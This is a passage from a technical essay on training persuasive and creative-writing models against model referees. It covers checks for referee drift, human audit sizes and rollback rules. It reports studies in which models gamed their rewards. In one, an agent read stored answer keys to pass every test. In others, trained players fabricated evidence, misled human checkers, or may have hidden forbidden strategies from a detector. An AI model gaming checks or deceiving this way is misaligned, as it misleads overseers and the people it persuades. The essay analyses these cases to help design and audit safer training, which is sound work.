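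Beating the previous round's player doesn't show that a player has improved overall, either. Suppose that essays built on statistics beat essays built on anecdotes 60% of the time, anecdotes beat plain argument 60% of the time, and plain argument beats statistics 60% of the time. A player that switches each round to the style that beats its current one will win 60% of its games against its predecessor every time, but return to its original style after three rounds.

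### Five checks, in order

1. **Re-score a fixed set of old outputs.** Save about 200 outputs before training and have the current referee score them again each round, with the prompt and settings it uses for training. The texts never change, so a shift larger than the referee's ordinary variation means that the referee has changed.
2. **Keep a hidden anchor.** In mathematics this is an answer key. For essays, a program can compare quotations and figures with their sources, which covers only part of quality but costs little. The results must stay out of the reward.
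3. **Score new outputs with every saved referee.** If the current version scores them higher than earlier versions do, updates to the referee account for part of the rise.
4. **Play new players against old ones.** Both write on the same questions, and one fixed referee picks the winners, reading each pair in both orders. This shows whether the players are still getting better at winning, and whether they are going round in circles.
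5. **Have people judge a blind sample.** The readers don't know which round an essay comes from or how the referee scored it.

The first four checks are cheap enough to run every round, and the human audit can follow at longer intervals. Each cause leaves a different pattern:

| Check | Better players | Changed referee | Unchanged referee that fails on new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old outputs, re-scored | Same scores | Scores move | Same scores |
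| New outputs, old and current referees | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| New players against old | New players win | No clear pattern | New players win |
| Hidden anchor and blind readers | Improvement | No improvement | No improvement, or a decline |

Better players and a failing referee look the same in every row of the table except the last. Re-scoring cannot tell them apart without a hidden anchor or human readers.

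The anchor also has to be hidden from the agent being tested. In Wahi's early tests, an agent that could open files found stored copies of the expected answers and passed all 47 cases in a set of contract reviews. Without file access, the same agent passed 68.1%. One badly written case revealed the cheating, because its expected answer could not be derived from the contract. Wahi now includes such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

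### Splitting a 20-point rise

Here is an invented run with a referee that learns. Each cell gives the percentage of essays accepted, and the readers are people judging blind samples:

| Who judges | Essays from round 0 | Essays from round 1 | Essays from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referee version 0 | **50** | 58 | 63 |
| Referee version 1 | 52 | **60** | 65 |
| Referee version 2 | 55 | 64 | **70** |
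| Readers | 40 | 46 | 46 |

The training log contains only the figures in bold, which rise steadily by 10 points a round. The other cells make it possible to split the rise:

- **Better players: 6 points.** Readers accepted 40% of the essays at the start and 46% at the end.
- **Unchanged referee failing on new outputs: 7 points.** Version 0 raised its acceptance rate by 13 points, from 50% to 63%, and only 6 of those points match the readers.
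- **Changed referee: 7 points.** Version 2 accepts 70% of the newest essays and version 0 accepts 63%.

All the real improvement came in the first round. In the second, 5 points of the gain came from updating the referee and 5 from new essays that the referee overrated even before the update.

The split depends a little on the order of the comparison. On the round 0 essays, version 2 is only 5 points more lenient than version 0, so a split based on this fixed set would assign 5 points to the change in the referee and the other 9 to the referee's failures on new outputs. The update increased leniency most on the newest essays, so a set of old essays can't fully measure the change. Both versions of the split are therefore worth reporting.

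### Catching an unannounced change

A designer who updates a referee on purpose can simply re-score the whole fixed set after each update. It is harder to notice when a company changes a model that the designer is renting. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, developed a test for this situation, in which a falling score might mean a worse product or a changed referee. It works as follows:

1. People score a fixed set of texts before monitoring starts.
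2. After every few new items, the current referee re-scores one text drawn at random from the set.
3. The code calculates g = (referee's score − human score + 1) / 2, which lies between 0 and 1, and compares it with b, the average of g for the original referee.
4. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that g has risen. Each result multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ × (g − b), where the stake λ depends only on earlier results. Another gambler bets that g has fallen.
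5. The alarm sounds when any gambler's wealth reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

With five criteria and α at 10%, there are ten gamblers and the threshold is 100. Suppose b is 0.5, λ is 1, and the referee's scores drift up by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then g rises to 0.6 and each re-scoring multiplies the wealth by 1.1, so the alarm sounds after 49 re-scorings. Real scores vary from text to text, which usually slows detection.

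If the referee hasn't changed, every bet is fair and each gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, each gambler then has at most a 1% chance of *ever* reaching a wealth of 100, so the chance of any false alarm among the ten gamblers is at most 10%. This holds no matter how often someone checks the results or when they decide to stop. Ordinary significance tests lack this protection. When Li repeated a standard 5% test after every new score, it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

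A separate test checks whether the scores of new items have fallen. If the test on the fixed set raises an alarm first, or within a specified number of items after the new-item test does, the method identifies the referee as the cause; otherwise, it identifies the product.

Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, replacing the referee, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash after the first 300. The change raised most scores slightly, by 0.07 at most. With 200 texts in the fixed set and one re-scoring for every five items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 items, or about 100 re-scorings. With 50 texts and one re-scoring for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 runs. On a second dataset, of summaries, the 200-text set-up detected it in 50 of 60 runs.

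A more lenient referee can't make scores fall, so that experiment didn't test whether the method identifies the right cause of a drop. A stricter prompt tested this by lowering the scores. When the method waited up to 300 items for the fixed set's alarm, it correctly attributed the drop to the referee in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries. Re-scoring too rarely worsened the results here as well. In a related test with an artificial change, the small set-up wrongly attributed 48 of 60 referee changes to the product.

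In self-play, the test on new items should check for rises in the score as well as falls, because a rise is usually the suspicious event. The larger limitation is that the fixed set can only detect changes in the referee. Zhou's frozen referee would have scored a set of old answers just as it had before training, even though it accepted far more of the player's later wrong answers.

### Replacing the referee with a newer version

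Designers also replace referees deliberately, often assuming that a newer model will be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this by having old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, so newer doesn't always mean stricter. The average score also turned out to be a poor summary of what had changed. Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

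| Kind of change | Sign | Main example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Scores shift but the order mostly holds | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Convert old scores to the new scale |
| Order | Texts change places | Gemma 3 to 4 | Re-score everything, or keep the old version |
| Resolution | Most texts get the same score | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Don't use the new version |

Under GRPO, a uniform shift in the referee's scores does not change the advantages, but it distorts the training log and changes what passes a fixed acceptance threshold. If the referee starts ranking outputs differently, the players learn something different. If it scores outputs of different quality nearly the same, the players have almost nothing to learn from.

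Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so a designer who read only the comments would have missed the problem. The version change replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, but much of that was noise, since scoring twice with the same version replaced about 45%. The collapse was specific to this task, and the same model could still tell good work from bad on code reviews.

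A new version of a referee that ranks texts differently may rank them better. Gemma 4, for example, scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than Gemma 3 did, and it separated sound proposals from flawed ones much more clearly. Re-scoring old texts can show that two versions disagree, but trusted labels are needed to determine which is better.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 referee calls before replacing a referee with a new version. The audit uses texts from the intended task, some known to be sound and others known to be flawed. The new version fails if more than half of its scores are the same, or if it barely separates the sound texts from the flawed ones. The audit then checks whether rankings differ more between the two versions than between two runs of the same version. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing most of their data, so the numbers are provisional.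 When they later applied the audit to a change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, it showed that the newer referee was stricter, and a larger test confirmed this.

All of this requires knowing which referee produced each score. *EPC* (2026), a protocol for measuring how a referee's preferences spread to the agents it scores, requires recording the referee's exact version, the service that ran it and the date, because the measurements can become outdated within weeks.

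### Drift without any change in the referee

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) defines judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human standard as the material it evaluates changes. The definition fits a frozen referee in self-play because the players keep producing new material.

Their remedy is to revise the referee's prompt when its average error over the most recent human-labelled items passes a threshold. They tested this on customer-service conversations after deliberately shifting the distribution of human scores. Revision restored much of the lost agreement, but no single method or schedule worked best everywhere. The test was easier than self-play because every item had a human score and nobody was training the chatbot to exploit the revised prompt.

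Revising a referee on human labels also means those labels can no longer fairly test it. Wahi tuned a referee of code quality on 15 software directories until 80% of its scores matched the human scores exactly. On the full suite of 54 directories, the same prompt agreed with the reference scores only 51.9% of the time. If the 54 include the 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

That drop is too large to be chance, but overfitting may not explain all of it. People had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to imitate them had scored the rest, so some of the disagreement could come from that model's mistakes. Either way, a designer who reported the 80% would have been badly misled. A referee should never be audited with the same labels that were used to revise it.

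### Playing new players against old ones

Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment shows how to measure progress when the win rate stays steady. In the experiment, Alice solves a problem and Bob criticises the solution. The researchers took players from different points in a run and matched each Alice with Bobs from the same point, 5% of the run earlier and 5% later.

Later Alices won more often against the same Bob until about 40% of the way through training, while later Bobs did better against the same Alice only for about the first 25%. Beyond those points, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling. Alice's accuracy on held-out problems levelled off at around the same point as her win rate, so cross-play showed when she stopped improving, without using the answer key.

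The agreement with accuracy may not carry over to essays. The referee decides who wins, so a player that learns to exploit the referee will also beat its older versions. Games between versions close together in training could also fail to reveal a slow cycle, in which every player beats the one just before it but the latest loses to the first. Each new player should also face a few much older ones, including the starting model.

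### How many human judgments an audit needs

Suppose readers accept a share p₁ of the old essays and p₂ of the new ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% significance test, the number of essays needed from each round is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Readers' acceptance, old → new | Essays needed from each round |
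|---|---|
| 40% → 60% | 95 |
| 40% → 50% | 385 |
| 40% → 46% | 1,065 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. Detecting the six-point gain in the worked example would take more than a thousand judgments per round, and an audit of 200 essays per round can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. A small audit may therefore miss a modest improvement.

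The same formula works for false-positive rates, but only wrong outputs count towards the sample size. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people accepted 29.6% of a model's wrong programs before training and 47.9% afterwards. Detecting a rise of that size takes about 108 wrong outputs from each version. If 60% of the outputs are wrong, people have to judge about 180 from each version to find that many.

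Comparing essays in pairs often takes less work. A reader sees an old and a new essay on the same question, in random order, and picks the better one. If readers prefer the new essay with probability p, detecting that preference takes about 1.96/(p − 0.5)² pairs. That is about 50 pairs for a true preference of 70%, 200 for 60% and 780 for 55%. I suggest also asking readers for an accept-or-reject verdict, because the comparison shows which essays are better but not whether either kind is good.

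Essays on the same question resemble one another, so m essays per question with a correlation of ρ require 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as many judgments. With five essays per question and a correlation of 0.3, the 385 judgments become about 850. Repeated audits also require more essays, because each audit is another chance for a false alarm. If nothing has changed, ten separate audits at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. Testing each at 0.5% keeps that chance below 5% but requires about 70% more essays.

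### Choosing what people read

The main sample should be random, with one essay from each of many questions, because any other choice biases the estimate. A smaller sample can target essays likely to reveal problems, such as those with the highest scores, which shape the players' training most, and those on which the current and original referees disagree most. Its results shouldn't be averaged with those from the main sample.

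Readers' standards can drift too. Mixing some round 0 essays into every audit, without identifying them as old, shows whether readers have become stricter or more lenient. New readers should judge some of these essays, because people may remember an essay they have already seen. Wen and colleagues let each person see a question only once and did not reveal which version of the model had written the output. Having two people independently judge about 50 of the essays is enough for a rough measure of how much readers agree.

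### Why readers can be misled too

To study training on human preferences, Wen and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People judged outputs from before and after training for 250 questions per task. The 35 experienced readers who judged the answers had three minutes and the full story, while the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run them.

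| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained model invented more convincing evidence about the stories and contradicted itself less, so its wrong answers were harder to spot. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they didn't miss the errors out of laziness.

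The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, and later work has weakened it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the training set-up cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never received the stories. The player could therefore still learn to sound convincing, but it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

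Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, gave it and the player the full stories, and used a newer player that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose and the hacking still didn't return. So missing information explains why the player failed to improve but doesn't fully explain the original hacking. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

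The critique weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary training on human preferences, but this kind of self-play can easily create a similarly flawed set-up. If the referee scores essays without sources and the players can't look anything up, the referee also rewards whatever sounds right. Wen's readers had the source and were still fooled more often after the model was trained, at least when they had only three minutes.

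An audit can measure this weakness by having other people check about 100 essays from each round thoroughly after the quick readings, with the sources and no time limit. If quick readers accept 30% of the bad essays from round 0 but 60% of those from round 10, the players have learned to mislead people as well as the referee. The quick audits then overstate progress, and the thorough ones should replace them.

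### When to stop or roll back

It is best to fix the rules before training, when nobody is yet attached to the results:

- **Pause if the fixed set's scores move without a planned update.** Restore the previous referee if possible, and discard the training done since the last re-scoring that showed no change.
- **Pause if more than half of a batch gets the same score on a graded scale.** The referee has probably lost its resolution, or the players have outgrown it.
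- **Stop if the score keeps rising but two audits in a row find no improvement.** Keep the earlier checkpoint, which has had less time to learn tricks, provided the audits were large enough to detect a gain worth having.
- **Roll back if readers rate the new essays clearly lower than those from an earlier checkpoint, or if the referee's J on new essays is within two standard errors of zero.** Return to the last checkpoint that passed an audit and change the referee before continuing. The checkpoint just before the alarm isn't safe, because every test takes time to detect a problem.

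Wahi's system applies a stricter rule, reversing a prompt change whenever the pass rate falls. This rule blocked 6 of the 13 changes that the system's automatic checks stopped, including one that would have cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi reports that re-running an unchanged suite rarely moved the result by more than one case, so even a small fall there was evidence of a real decline. Human audits of essays are noisier. If two checkpoints are equally good, the later one will look worse about half the time. With 200 essays from each, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a fall of 10 points is a more reasonable trigger.

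Noise also inflates the audit result of the checkpoint that scores highest. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, readers would accept 40% of the essays from each, and every audit uses 200 essays. The best result will average about 45% by chance alone. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a final audit with new essays and new questions, and researchers should report that audit's result.

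## Persuasion and writing, where there is no answer key

Referee exploitation means raising the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In persuasion, the task is to win over an audience. If the audience is the referee, any trick that wins can look like a legitimate way of doing the task. Whether it is one depends on the designer's target:

- **Persuading this referee.** Success is the verdict itself, so exploitation is impossible by definition. Few designers want this, but a training loop with no outside checks optimises for it.
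- **Persuading people.** Success is a change in what the intended readers believe or choose. A trick that works only on the model counts as exploitation.
- **Persuading people of what is true or good for them.** The change has to survive when readers learn the facts. A trick that fools people counts as exploitation too.

An invented statistic that convinces both the referee and the readers meets the first two targets but fails the last.

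### Debate strategies evolved to win or to inform

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compares rewarding debaters for winning with rewarding them for leading the referee to the truth. Its method, DebateQD, evolves prompts without changing the model's weights. It starts with 35 short strategies, five in each of seven families such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception (one deception prompt is simply "You lie"). The strategies compete in debates like those of Khan and colleagues, in which each side defends an assigned answer and the referee hasn't read the story. After each tournament, the code drops the weaker half of each family and a model writes new strategies based on the survivors, for 20 generations.

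The two versions differ only in their objective. Under the persuasion objective, a strategy's Elo rating rises when it wins, whichever answer it defended. Under the truth objective, two strategies form a team, and the team's rating rises when the referee picks the correct answer.

The table shows the referee's accuracy on the training questions minus its accuracy on new ones, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for persuasion and the second for truth:

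| Training questions | 7B model | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

Persuasion has the lower figure in 10 of the 12 cells. The headline difference of 13.94 points comes from the smallest model, trained on only three questions.

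Reedi and colleagues conclude that competition teaches reasoning that transfers better, but a simpler explanation is that the persuasion objective never uses the correct answers, so it can't overfit to them. The truth objective keeps whatever strategies led to right answers on the training questions, and with only three questions, many strategies will get them right by luck. A small gap between training and test accuracy also doesn't mean high accuracy, since a strategy that does equally badly on both sets has a gap of zero.

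Test accuracy is better evidence, and on that measure the persuasion objective often matched or beat the truth objective, so selecting for wins did not make the referee less accurate. But measuring accuracy required an answer key, and every debate included an opponent who had read the story. A persuasive essay usually has neither. Worryingly, in a 7B run, the deception family overtook rationality in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues advise against using the persuasion objective alone.

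### Winning simulated customers, voters and readers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) gave the opponent no way to expose a falsehood. The players, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. For each of 1,024 training items per task, a player wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini, simulating 20 different people, chose between them. The player then trained on the version the majority chose. In the text feedback variant, it also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought of both versions.

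GPT-4o then compared the trained players' messages with the source material. These are the results for text feedback, with the win rate given as points above an even 50%:

| Player and task | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
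| Qwen, elections | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |

The prompts told the players to stay truthful, but one trained player described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description named no material, and another changed a bombing's reported death toll from 78 to 80. The simulated audience chose between messages without seeing the source, so it could not penalise either invention.

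The paper's headline figures make the effect look more dramatic than its table does. The paper pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but that rise is from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the one that produced the sales increase raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

Success and deception did not always increase together. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose, but election disinformation was unchanged on average. The evidence suggests that the risk of deception depends on the model, the task and the audience.

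El and Zou also had people compare the product descriptions, and they preferred the trained Llama's to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated customers had preferred them 55.9% of the time. So the player had learned to persuade both people and the referee, at least for one model and one task. El and Zou asked people which description would make them more likely to buy, so the results don't show whether they would have been happy with the purchase.

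### Stronger training and attempts to repair it

Later experiments put more pressure on the player. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of historical trials at the Old Bailey in London. The player acts as prosecutor and has a fixed list of evidence that the juror, a frozen Qwen3.5-35B model, can't see. The reward is the rise in the juror's probability of convicting after three exchanges, plus a small bonus for correct format.

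After 100 steps of GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter player raised the estimate of a juror who started at 10% by an average of 0.86, up from 0.49 before training. The player's fabricated claims as prosecutor increased from about one per trial to more than six, although its prompt included an instruction to be honest. It also fabricated more in two tasks it hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

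Some honest methods, such as logical argument, also went with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward simply didn't distinguish them from fabrication. Wei and colleagues tried several repairs:

- **Instructions and clean examples.** Explaining which strategies were forbidden, and fine-tuning on honest arguments first, helped at the start. The benefit faded as training went on.
- **Training the player to recognise fabrications.** It became almost perfect at spotting them and went on using misaligned strategies about as often as before.
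- **A penalty for each forbidden strategy.** This cut the number of misaligned strategies by more than half, but the juror's belief shift then improved by only about 27% over the untrained player's. Adding honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini gave a better trade-off.

The penalty worked better against coercion, such as ordering the juror to convict, than against distortion. The model that detected forbidden strategies for the penalty also measured the final results, so some of the improvement could come from players learning to hide those strategies. Wei and colleagues show that a designer has to include honesty in the reward, and that whatever detects dishonesty then becomes another referee that players can exploit.

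Other results are mixed. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents trained to bargain gained more and deceived more, although deception was not rewarded, and training both sides together in self-play reduced their combined welfare. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change after 50 steps of GRPO. The run was short and updated only a small set of added weights, so the result is more a limit on how quickly to expect the problem than evidence against the other findings.

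### Training on what real people came to believe

A referee can also learn from how people change their minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults gave their views on a political issue before and after talking to a model. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model to predict belief change. At each turn, the reward model then selected the reply with the highest predicted belief change from at least 12 candidates.

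With Llama models, this selection moved people's views by a further 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The referee worked as intended, since people were more persuaded, but the result is partly a failure if the goal is to persuade them of what is true.

The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. Persuasiveness rose with the number of checkable claims, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A likely explanation is that a model pushed to supply more facts runs out of ones it can support. If so, a designer could fact-check the claims and lose little persuasive force, which is more encouraging than the trade-off in the Old Bailey experiment. The jurors in that experiment were models, though, and may be easier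 to persuade with fabricated evidence than people are.

Simulated audiences differ from people in other ways. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their belief after every message. About half barely changed their minds, and the rest shifted early and then drifted part of the way back. Ordinary prompted models failed to reproduce these patterns. A simulator that tracks a network of related beliefs came much closer, scoring 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary model. GPT-5.4 gave those scores, so they need a human check. The choice of simulator also changed which persuader ranked highest, so a designer could select the wrong player even if no player exploited the simulator.

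Varying the audience helps somewhat. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), persuaders trained against a mixture of simulated receivers changed beliefs more on held-out cases than persuaders trained against one type. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that a persuader also succeeded with models not used in its training. Neither result shows that these persuaders would succeed with people, because models share weaknesses.

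### Stories trained on a referee and tested on readers

The most informative study on fiction is *Rewarding Creativity* by Li, Lei and colleagues (2026). They trained a referee to compare two continuations of a story, write out its reasons and name the better one. The training data included more than 4,000 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, and pairs on which several leading models agreed.

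On 500 new pairs, the choices matched the screenwriters' as follows:

| Referee | Agreement with screenwriters |
|---|---|
| Trained referee that gives reasons, 32B | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Trained reward model that gives only a score, 32B | 54.1% |

Even the best referee disagreed with the experts on almost a third of the pairs, compared with half for guessing. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because two screenwriters would also disagree on some pairs. The score-only model was barely distinguishable from guessing.

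Li and colleagues then trained a 72-billion-parameter player with GRPO. In each group, the code picked one story at random as a reference, and every other story earned +1 if the referee preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. This takes little compute, but the player learns little from a group with a weak reference. If the reference is the worst of eight stories, the other seven all earn +1 and the player learns nothing about which of them is best.

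People compared the resulting stories on 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained player to its starting point 72.4% of the time and to Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.1% of the time, with the rest split between ties and losses. It won 62.7% of comparisons against a player trained in the same way on the score-only reward model. An imperfect referee therefore still produced a gain that readers noticed, and a better one produced a larger gain. In the SpyRL study, students also preferred the trained model's writing.

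Referees' judgments differ more clearly from readers' when the referee sees more than the reader does, as in Pan and colleagues' college-essay experiment. When only models have judged the writing, as with the player that misled gpt-oss-120b, a high win rate may not reflect what readers would prefer.

Researchers disagree about which form of referee suits writing. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that comparing two texts reduces the bias towards long answers found in single scores, and *Writing-RL* (2025) also uses comparisons to reward long-form writing. *RLMR* (2025) keeps a single score, from a reward model trained on 200,000 human choices, and adds a separate pass-or-fail check that the text meets every stated constraint. Kenton and colleagues' player exploited pairwise comparison faster in mathematics, so the format alone does not prevent exploitation.

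Much less is known about length, style and variety. Outputs tend to get longer unless something prevents it. This happened with GAD's chat answers and with *SCOPE* before its length penalty. In one DebateQD run, even the strategy prompts grew from about 10 words to more than 200. Human win rates don't show whether style has narrowed, because a reader comparing two stories can't tell whether hundreds of others have the same opening. DebateQD kept its strategies varied partly by evolving each family separately. A designer could do something similar by training on several genres or voices and never letting one replace another. For stories, the simplest test of variety is to give readers eight from each version of the model and ask which set is more varied.

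### A referee that likes long, emphatic essays

Consider an invented frozen referee that gives an essay one point for every 400 words, one point for every four emphatic phrases ("undeniably", "the simple truth is") and up to five points for its argument. The designer doesn't know this. A player trains against it for three rounds:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per essay | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
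| Emphatic phrases per essay | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Referee's score | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Starting essays, scored again | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Quotations and figures found in sources | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Score after trimming to 400 words and two emphatic phrases | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Different arguments in 16 essays on one question | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Wins over starting essays, another model judging | – | 70% | 80% | 84% |
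| Wins over starting essays, quick readers | – | 64% | 62% | 55% |
| Wins over starting essays, careful readers | – | 60% | 51% | 40% |

Scoring the starting essays again shows that the referee hasn't changed, and the source check shows that the player isn't inventing facts. Both results are correct, but neither reveals the referee's bias toward length and emphasis. The second model adds to the problem because it has the same bias, so its scores appear to confirm the gain.

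A more revealing test is to have an editor shorten each essay, removing the extra emphasis but keeping the arguments, and then have the referee score the result. The trimmed essays keep only 0.5 of the 1.5 points gained in round 1 and none of the points gained in round 2. In round 3 the arguments get worse, though the scores of the untrimmed essays still rise. The number of different arguments across essays begins to fall in round 2, which comparing single essays would not show.

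The careful readers have the sources, an opposing essay and no time limit. With 200 pairs per round, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so their 60% in round 1 is a real gain, their 51% is a tie and their 40% is a real decline. The quick readers' 55% could be chance.

Which version to keep depends on the target. Round 3 is best at persuading this referee. Rounds 1 and 2 are about equally good at persuading people who read quickly. Only round 1 is better than the starting version at persuading people who have checked the case. A length penalty would have helped but not solved the problem, because going from two emphatic phrases to ten adds two points at any length.

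### Is preference all there is to measure?

One position is that readers' choice is the only standard for such tasks. Li and colleagues write that a single ground truth is meaningless in creative writing. If every reader preferred one ending, it's hard to say what fact would make the other better. A designer who overrules readers for liking emphatic prose is substituting personal taste for theirs. Designers can also measure preference, with known error.

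This position supports model referees less than it may seem to. If readers' preferences are the standard, a referee is wrong whenever its choices differ from theirs, and the trained story referee's choices differed from screenwriters' on 32% of pairs. The position also doesn't settle whose preferences count. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their referee reflects its particular annotators, and a referee that suits screenwriters could misjudge what children or poetry readers enjoy.

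The other position is that readers can be mistaken by their own standards. Someone who chose the silicone watch case would probably choose differently on learning that nobody had said it was silicone. The buyer would call the original choice a mistake, so we don't need a theory of good writing to call it one. Beliefs also change with time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, so a referee trained on immediate reactions is partly trained on effects that fade.

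Considered judgement also has problems. It takes more time, and the result depends on which sources and counterarguments the readers receive. Careful readers may still disagree, and someone can change their mind about a poem on a second reading even though neither reading was a mistake.

For persuasive essays, considered judgement seems the better standard, because essays make claims and readers generally want to know if those claims are false. For fiction, the preference of a stated group of readers may be the best standard available. The thorough second reading suggested for audits can show how much the choice of standard matters. If most of the verdicts that change on the second reading go against the newer essays, the player has learned to write essays that win when read quickly but do less well when read carefully.
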